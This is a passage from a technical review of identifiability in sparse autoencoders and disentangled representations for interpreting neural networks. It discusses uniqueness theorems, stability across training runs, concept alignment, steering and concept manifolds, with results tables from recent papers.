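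The three columns d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (1, 1)/√2 lie in a plane. Any two of them are linearly independent, so codes with one active feature are unique, but three columns in a plane are always linearly dependent, so codes with two active features may not be unique.

| Activation | Description | Active features | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | d_1 + d_2 | 2 | 2 |
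| (1, 1) | 1.41 d_3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (2, 1) | 2 d_1 + d_2 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 1) | d_1 + 1.41 d_3 | 2 | 2.41 |

If d_1 stands for "large" and d_2 for "blue", then d_3 means "large and blue". Many methods encourage sparsity by penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This penalty favours describing the activation with the combined feature, even if the activation arose from the two separate ones.

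Zhou and Klindt use the uniqueness condition in a second theorem, which assumes that the labels depend on many sparse factors only through a smaller number n′ of linear combinations. A network with at least n′ neurons then learns a linear code that maps two factor vectors to the same point exactly when those combinations do. If the combinations satisfy the uniqueness condition, so does the learned code, and the sparse factors can be recovered from it. The compression in this theorem comes from how the labels depend on the factors. A network with too few neurons for the labels would still distort the factors nonlinearly.

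In their simulations, a sparse decoder trained on the true factors recovered them almost perfectly, while ordinary linear regression explained only a fraction n′/n of the factors' variance. Without access to the true factors, dictionary learning reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and less when more were active. The drop is unsurprising because the theorem assumes the matrix is known, while dictionary learning must also find it.

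In 2015, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer studied when sparse data determine both the dictionary and the codes. The idea is easiest to see with two active features at a time. Suppose any four columns of the true dictionary are linearly independent and every pair of features occurs together in many different strengths, so that each pair fills out its own plane. Another dictionary with the same number of columns must reproduce all these planes. Each pair of its columns spans only one plane, so each pair must span a different true plane. Every column of the new dictionary therefore lies in at least two true planes. Two true planes meet only at zero or along a column they share, so every new column is a multiple of a true one.

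This argument depends on the rival dictionary having no more columns than the true one. A larger dictionary could contain all the true columns plus extra columns for common combinations, such as "large and blue", and fit the data equally well.

### What a low training loss establishes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary from a network's activations. A typical encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero. The common TopK design keeps only the k largest. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary columns. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, and some designs add a penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

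Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causality and interpretability, that success at this objective does not identify a model's concepts. It shows that the SAE has found one sparse description with a low error, but several descriptions may do about equally well. Claiming that a feature is the model's own concept requires conditions under which all of these descriptions agree, up to order and scale. The problem is worse in the three-column example, because the penalty is lower for the combined feature. High scores for automatic explanations of features don't establish the claim either. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such scores were high even for random structure.

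They place this argument on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. They class the SAE objective as evidence of association and the claim of finding a unique set of concepts as counterfactual. That classification is debatable, since observations alone can determine a unique dictionary, as the argument with planes shows. Their argument about missing conditions is stronger, because those conditions point to specific checks. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a low loss cannot show which feature is which.

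### Do sparse autoencoders agree across training runs?

Comparing two training runs of the same SAE from different seeds tests its statistical identifiability, even if nobody knows the true concepts. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello make such comparisons in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They cite Paulo and Belrose (2025) as evidence that sparse codes are often unstable even when dictionaries appear fairly stable.

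The main obstacle here is reconstruction error, not the condition on 2k columns. Nelson and colleagues used activations with 768 dimensions and codes with 40 active features, so the condition concerns sets of 80 columns, and randomly chosen columns would almost certainly meet it. But the condition guarantees uniqueness only when reconstruction is exact. If two columns of length 1 are one degree apart, swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction by less than 2 per cent of the coefficient, so an SAE with a larger error than that can use either.

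The theory of compressed sensing therefore uses a stricter condition, the restricted isometry property. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for all sufficiently sparse codes z, with δ small. Roughly, any small set of columns must be nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 columns there are more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40, so nobody can check them all. Nelson and colleagues require the property only for combinations of features that arise from pairs of actual inputs. They prove that two SAEs that meet this condition and reconstruct the data well have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error. Features must also occur in varied combinations, so no two may always appear together.

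A stable dictionary alone is not enough. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has a rival that reconstructs the data within the same tolerance but activates different features. They make three changes to the TopK design:

1. Coefficients may be negative, so that one column can represent both a direction and its opposite.
2. A penalty pushes columns towards being perpendicular if the encoder is likely to use them for the same input.
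3. The encoder refines the code over five steps instead of computing it in one.

They then matched columns across runs and measured how similar the matched columns were and how much the sets of active features overlapped. Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The table adds the changes one at a time. Pythia-160M is a language model and DINOv2 is an image model.

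| SAE | Overlap, synthetic data | Error, Pythia | Column similarity, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia | Overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.40 means two TopK runs share roughly 23 of the 40 features active on a given Pythia input. Allowing negative coefficients raises the shared number to about 31.

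The full method is almost perfectly stable on synthetic data, where the true directions are random and the coefficients take both signs. The ordinary TopK design is at a disadvantage on this data because it allows only positive coefficients. With clustered true directions, the full method's overlap falls to 0.87. On the two real networks, it has the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest overlap. None of the three versions improves both measures on either network. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimisation misses the best solution. Whatever the cause, the results support the argument against using a low loss as evidence of identification.

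### Do the features add up?

All these theorems assume that activations are sums of separate features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a consequence of this. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should leave the features for "shovel" active and add some more. They took 200 nouns, put up to five adjectives in front of each, and looked at which features were active on the noun.

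Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the features active for the bare noun switched off, and more did so as adjectives were added. In toy data built from additive features, sufficiently wide SAEs had largely passed the same test. A specific feature may replace general ones, as d_3 replaces d_1 and d_2 in the example, but this is probably not the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce such replacement showed similar losses. In the middle layers of one small model, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. The experiment cannot show whether the model itself represents the noun differently or the SAE describes it inconsistently.

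If activations are a nonlinear function of the concepts, a linear dictionary is the wrong model. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study what can still be recovered from the pattern of which factors affect which observed variables. They prove that, for any two groups of observed variables, the factors affecting both groups can be separated from those affecting only one. This allows blocks of factors to be separated but, like structural sparsity, doesn't help with the single disc.

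### Learning from differences

Another approach keeps the linear dictionary but trains on pairs of texts. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) subtract one text's activation from the other's and learn a sparse code for the difference. In one example, the phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three respects but share the shape and the object.

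Subtraction cancels every concept the two texts share, which can make an ambiguous dictionary usable. In the three-column example, if the pairs differ only in the first two concepts, every difference is a combination of d_1 and d_2. These are independent, so the ambiguity with d_3 disappears. If the pairs could differ in all three concepts, two dimensions would still be too few.

The guarantee needs four conditions:

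1. The model encodes concepts linearly.
2. The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are independent, so there can be no more such concepts than dimensions.
3. The changes point in enough directions to span all the varying concepts.
4. The sets of concepts that change are varied enough, and the sizes of the changes are continuous.

The first three allow the concepts to be recovered up to a linear map. The fourth, combined with a limit on the average number of non-zero entries in the code, leaves only the concepts' order and scale undetermined. As with the pairs of discs, a code that mixed the concepts would change along more axes than one that kept them separate.

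The learner doesn't need to know which concepts changed. With two varying concepts, some pairs must differ only in the first and others only in the second. With three, pairs that each differ in two concepts are enough, as long as all three combinations occur. The concepts may be correlated. However, the theorem sets the sparsity limit to the true average number of changes, which a user doesn't know. The practical method also replaces the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values.

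Joshi and colleagues compared the method with four ordinary SAEs on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each dataset, the table gives the MCC between learned axes and labelled concepts for the method and for the best ordinary SAE. The last column is for a linear probe, which has access to the labels.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
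| Words changing language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The lead is clear only on the correlated concepts, where the theory gives the most reason to expect one. On the four existing datasets in the lower rows, the lead is between 0.01 and 0.08, and for refusal and the biographies it is smaller than the reported variation between runs. Those experiments also used codes as wide as the model's activations, because nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text. The theorem assumes a code with exactly one axis per varying concept, and in a separate test MCC fell substantially as the code grew beyond that size.

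## Is a code that separates the factors therefore interpretable and useful?

Discussions of disentanglement often conflate the claims that the data determine the code uniquely, that its axes match concepts people hold, and that it helps with some task. Principal component analysis shows that uniqueness doesn't guarantee meaning. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) points out that its components are well defined but often hard to interpret. For example, suppose the size s and hue c of many discs each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The principal components are (s + c)/√2, with variance 1.5, and (c − s)/√2, with variance 0.5. Everyone who analyses these data gets the same two axes, up to sign, but they are turned 45 degrees from the size and hue axes, so each mixes the two factors.

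Moran and Aragam ask separately whether a factor can be interpreted at all and whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. Identifiability and the mixing function both help with the first question. For example, if a factor affects a group of genes that share a biological function, researchers can interpret the factor through that function. But "meaningful" has no formal definition, and even "size" can refer to the dimensions of an object, the length of a file or the number of people in a city.

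### Whose concepts?

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines interpretability in relation to a particular person. In its model, factors in the world produce an observation, a machine turns the observation into a code, and a person turns the code into their own concepts, which can differ from the factors. A colour-blind person can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that make up an image, and the word "intraepithelial" is useful to a doctor but not to most patients. Someone who runs a disc printer may care how much ink each disc uses, which depends on both size and hue, but the straight code has no axis for ink even though it separates the factors perfectly.

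Imagine that the person has a knob for each concept and a display of the machine's code. They turn a knob, see which axis moves, and give that axis the concept's name. This works if the code is *aligned* with the concepts, which requires two things of every axis that is meant to be interpretable:

1. The axis depends on only one concept.
2. As the concept's value increases, the average value of the axis always rises or always falls.

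Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is a stronger requirement. If discs come in ten sizes, an encoder could number them in a scrambled order. The axis would depend only on size, but a reader couldn't tell from a higher number whether a disc was larger or smaller.

If a theorem recovers each continuous factor up to a continuous, invertible function, the second condition already holds for the true factors, because such a function on an interval always rises or always falls. But the theorem can't guarantee that the true factors are the person's concepts.

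Perfect alignment isn't always necessary. People often communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and only the concepts that appear in an explanation have to match. Alignment isn't always sufficient either, since a reader may be inattentive or have too much information.

### Concept leakage and the case for labels

A network trained on labels to match a person's concepts can predict the labels accurately and still store other information on the same axes, which researchers call concept leakage. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, an encoder learns shape and size from fully labelled dSprites images in which every sprite is at the centre. The next task is to tell whether a sprite is closer to the top-right or the bottom-left corner. The answer depends only on position, but a predictor that uses only the shape and size axes can still do better than chance. This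 can happen because training on centred sprites did nothing to prevent position from affecting those axes.

Leakage can also occur on familiar images. Suppose a network describes cats and dogs by two concepts, "has fur" and "has a tail", which are true of nearly all of them. If the fur axis can take any value between 0 and 1, it might be 0.8 for cats and 0.9 for dogs, so that it also indicates which animal is shown. Earlier work attributed leakage to the use of continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts, but Marconato and colleagues attribute it to the failure to separate fur from whatever distinguishes the two animals.

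They measure leakage by how much the concept axes improve the best possible prediction of a label that should be unrelated to them. They prove that leakage is zero if the axes contain no information about the irrelevant factors. They also claim the converse, but their argument for it applies a standard inequality in the wrong direction. The axes can contain less information about the label than about position. For instance, they might encode only how far the sprite lies along the line that divides the two classes. If the sprites are evenly spread, this doesn't help to predict the class, so the measured leakage is zero even though the axes contain information about position. Zero measured leakage on one task is therefore weak evidence that the axes contain no information about the irrelevant factors.

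There is a good case for using concept labels despite leakage. Moran and Aragam argue that because what counts as meaningful is subjective, information about it must come from outside the observations, such as from concept labels, metadata or notes on the environment. One method they cite requires the factors to predict an auxiliary label, and another learns from groups of data that each share a concept.

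Separating the factors can reduce the number of labels needed. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching a code to a person's ℓ yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if the code mixes the concepts, but a number proportional to ℓ if it is aligned with them. For ten concepts, that means up to 1,024 examples for a mixed code and perhaps a few dozen for an aligned one. The labels should come from the person who will use the code, because the same word may have a different meaning in a public dataset. How to collect these labels cheaply is still an open problem.

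### Learning from few examples

Some of the best early evidence that separated codes are useful comes from van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* They trained 360 encoders on versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, using six VAE variants with six settings each and five random seeds per setting, and then trained 3,600 networks to solve puzzles from the resulting codes.

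The puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test. Each shows a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the network must choose the missing image from six options. Between one and three factors stay constant along each row. For example, the three objects in a row might all have the same size. Each wrong answer breaks at least one of these rules. The networks trained on 32 new puzzles per step for up to 100,000 steps, and the team tested accuracy every 1,000 steps to see how quickly each network learned.

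Networks generally learned from fewer puzzles when their codes had higher disentanglement scores. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the Shapes3D experiment with encoders trained on pairs of images. Networks whose encoders reconstructed the pairs better also did better on the puzzles, but only when they had seen few puzzles. By contrast, the 12,000-model study had found no reliable gain in sample efficiency on the simpler task of predicting single factors.

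The disc codes suggest why the benefit might fade with more data. If three discs have the same size but different hues, the first axis of the straight code is constant across them. In the turned code, both axes vary and only their difference is constant. A network can learn to compute that difference, but it needs examples to do so.

The evidence is correlational, so encoders with higher scores may differ in other ways. Van Steenkiste and colleagues point out that some disentanglement scores may partly reward codes that are easy to read out, whether or not they separate the factors. They also found that most encoders reconstructed the images well, so missing information is less likely to explain the differences. The puzzles also suit codes that separate the factors, because their rules concern the same factors as the scores. With a rule such as "every disc in a row uses the same amount of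 ink", the straight code might have no advantage.

### Combinations absent from training

One might expect a system that represents size and hue separately to handle a large red disc after seeing only large blue and small red ones. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this idea by leaving combinations out of the training data. For discs that vary in size, hue and position, the easiest test would leave out a single combination, such as a large red disc in the top-left corner. A harder test would leave out large red discs in every position.

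The follow-up paper *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) reports that VAEs with highly disentangled codes passed the easiest test but failed the harder ones. Montero and colleagues got the same result when they bypassed the encoder and supplied perfectly disentangled codes, so better separation would not have solved the problem.

In that case, the fault must lie in how the decoder combines the factors. If their effects on the image simply add up, three familiar images determine the missing one:

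x(large, red) = x(large, blue) + x(small, red) − x(small, blue).

For the discs, this formula gives a red centre with a blue ring. The pixels in the ring are grey in both small discs, so they keep the colour of the large blue disc. Size and hue interact at these pixels, and a code with the values "large" and "red" doesn't determine how. The decoder has to get this from training data or an inductive bias.

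Later work has mostly confirmed that separation is not enough. *Lost in Latent Space* suggests that some earlier successes may have come from tests that left out very few combinations of factors. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) tested how well a model could predict the factors from VAE codes when the images differed from the training data. Disentanglement had a less straightforward effect than researchers usually assume, and the encoders seemed to lose their ability to separate factors on such images. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalization unclear, and cites a 2024 study in which highly disentangled models failed when factors interacted.

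Partial separation can still be useful. *FlowComposer* (2026) studies models that recognise an attribute and an object in a photograph, including pairs absent from training. Removing the component that separates attribute features from object features clearly lowered both overall scores on all the datasets. Yet the separation was far from complete, since the attribute features still predicted the object much better than chance, and the object features did the same for the attribute. On some datasets, the component also seemed to remove useful information.

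*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examines models that recognise concepts perfectly in new combinations. Under the paper's requirements, such a model's code must be a sum of separate parts, one per concept, in perpendicular directions. The turned code qualifies, because size and hue still move it in perpendicular directions. So this kind of generalisation may need a separate direction for each concept, but those directions don't have to line up with the code's axes.

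### Steering one concept at a time

Researchers also want to control language models by steering, which means changing a feature's value while the model runs. If a feature represents only sentiment, one might expect steering it to change only the sentiment of the text. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* for four concepts: sentiment, domain (such as news or science), voice (active or passive) and tense.

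A grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with known values for four concepts, including sentiment and domain. Repeating some sentences could make two concept values correlated, such as positive sentiment and the science domain. Several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and linear probes were then trained on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

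Probes had the highest MCC unless the correlation in the training data exceeded 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between texts, were usually among the best unsupervised methods, and stronger correlations did not lower their scores. On the DCI metrics, all the SAEs scored high for disentanglement and informativeness but low for completeness. Most features followed one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe typically needed about ten features to reach full accuracy.

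DCI can overrate codes that have many more axes than factors, as the SAE codes do here. However, the models' original activations also have many more axes than the four concepts, and they scored much lower, so the SAEs probably improved the separation.

To test steering, Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. *Selectivity* is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in the other three concepts. *Independence* compares the intended change with the changes that the other concepts' features cause in the same target. The table gives average scores for training data with a correlation of 0.1.

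| SAE | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects total about 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values of the other concepts, so each averages roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the intended effect. For the TopK SAE on Pythia, this average is about 15 per cent, much better but still noticeable. Some individual features did well, with selectivity as high as 1.29. Increasing the correlation in the training data to 0.9 lowered some averages and raised others.

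Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and found that the combined effect almost perfectly matched the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Interactions between features therefore don't explain the side effects. The turned code shows how effects can add up without being selective. Increasing its first axis by 1 raises both size and hue by 0.71, and increasing its second by 1 lowers size and raises hue by the same amount. Changing both axes gives the sum of these effects, even though each axis changes both factors.

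The SAE features need a different explanation, since their high disentanglement scores suggest that they don't blend concepts in this way. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. The strength of the intervention may also contribute, because five times the highest activation is far outside the range that later layers normally receive. The selectivity scores come only from this setting, and the sentences cover a narrow range of text and only four concepts. The experiment therefore shows that a well-separated feature can have broad side effects, but not how common those effects are in ordinary use.

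Changing one concept in a representation should sometimes change another. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and Marconato and colleagues argue that a person would expect changing the represented temperature to change the represented colour too. A steering test should therefore penalise only side effects that don't follow from the relations between the concepts.

### Concepts that need more than one axis

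Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit on one axis, for the same reason that the colours on the colour circle don't. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) credit Engels and colleagues (2024) with showing that language models represent weekdays in a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues also found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They call these manifolds, a mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

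The curves appear to affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. A longer move in a straight line can stray far from the curve. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday on a straight line is only 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

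An SAE can represent such a circle in several ways. Two columns of its dictionary can span the plane that contains the circle, with both coefficients varying smoothly from day to day. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*. The SAE can also *tile* the circle, using different features for different days. In practice, they found a mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*, in which many redundant features are active and few are specific.

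Capture is provably possible for a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace if k columns of the dictionary span the subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and the absolute cosine between any two columns is below 1/(2k − 1). For the weekday circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so the lines along any two columns must be more than about 70.5 degrees apart. A dictionary with several nearly identical columns can't meet this condition. The proof also assumes an ideal method for finding the sparse coefficients, which a trained encoder only approximates. In synthetic data with known manifolds, capture worked best with about four active features and got worse with more or fewer.

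This account is another explanation for why SAEs from different runs disagree. Any two independent directions in the plane can describe the circle, and there are many ways to tile it, so two runs may use different features for the same structure. The account also explains why steering one feature may work badly, since pushing an activation in a single direction moves it off the circle.

One reply is to separate blocks of axes instead of single axes. A block can hold the whole circle, and the non-mixing requirement then applies between blocks. The symmetry-based definition already allows blocks, as do the theorems on recovering one block per object. Marconato and colleagues extend alignment to blocks, and Bhalla and colleagues propose treating geometric objects as the basic units of interpretability.

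This solves the problem with circles, but individual axes lose their meaning. Within a block, the data may determine the code only up to an arbitrary invertible map, so someone has to work out which positions correspond to which days before reading or changing a value. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require that a person be able to predict how the block will change. Shifting, turning and rescaling an object's coordinates would usually meet this requirement, but a conformal map of its position might not, even though it loses no information.

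The blocks are also hard to find, because a dictionary with 4,096 columns has about 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion triples. Bhalla and colleagues narrow the search by looking for features that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely. They include the rare cases because features for Monday and Thursday, for example, may seldom be active on the same word even though they belong to one circle. On synthetic data, the groups they found matched the true manifolds, but they warn that the method is unreliable when features respond to several concepts.

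Finally, a code can meet the separation requirement trivially by putting all its factors in one block. Nothing is then mixed between blocks, but no factors have been separated. The theorems on mechanistic independence rule this out by requiring blocks that can't be split any further. Marconato and colleagues instead ask whether the concepts in a block belong together for the person using it. For example, "nose shape" and "sky colour" should not share a block. They suggest user studies to test whether people can follow how a block changes.
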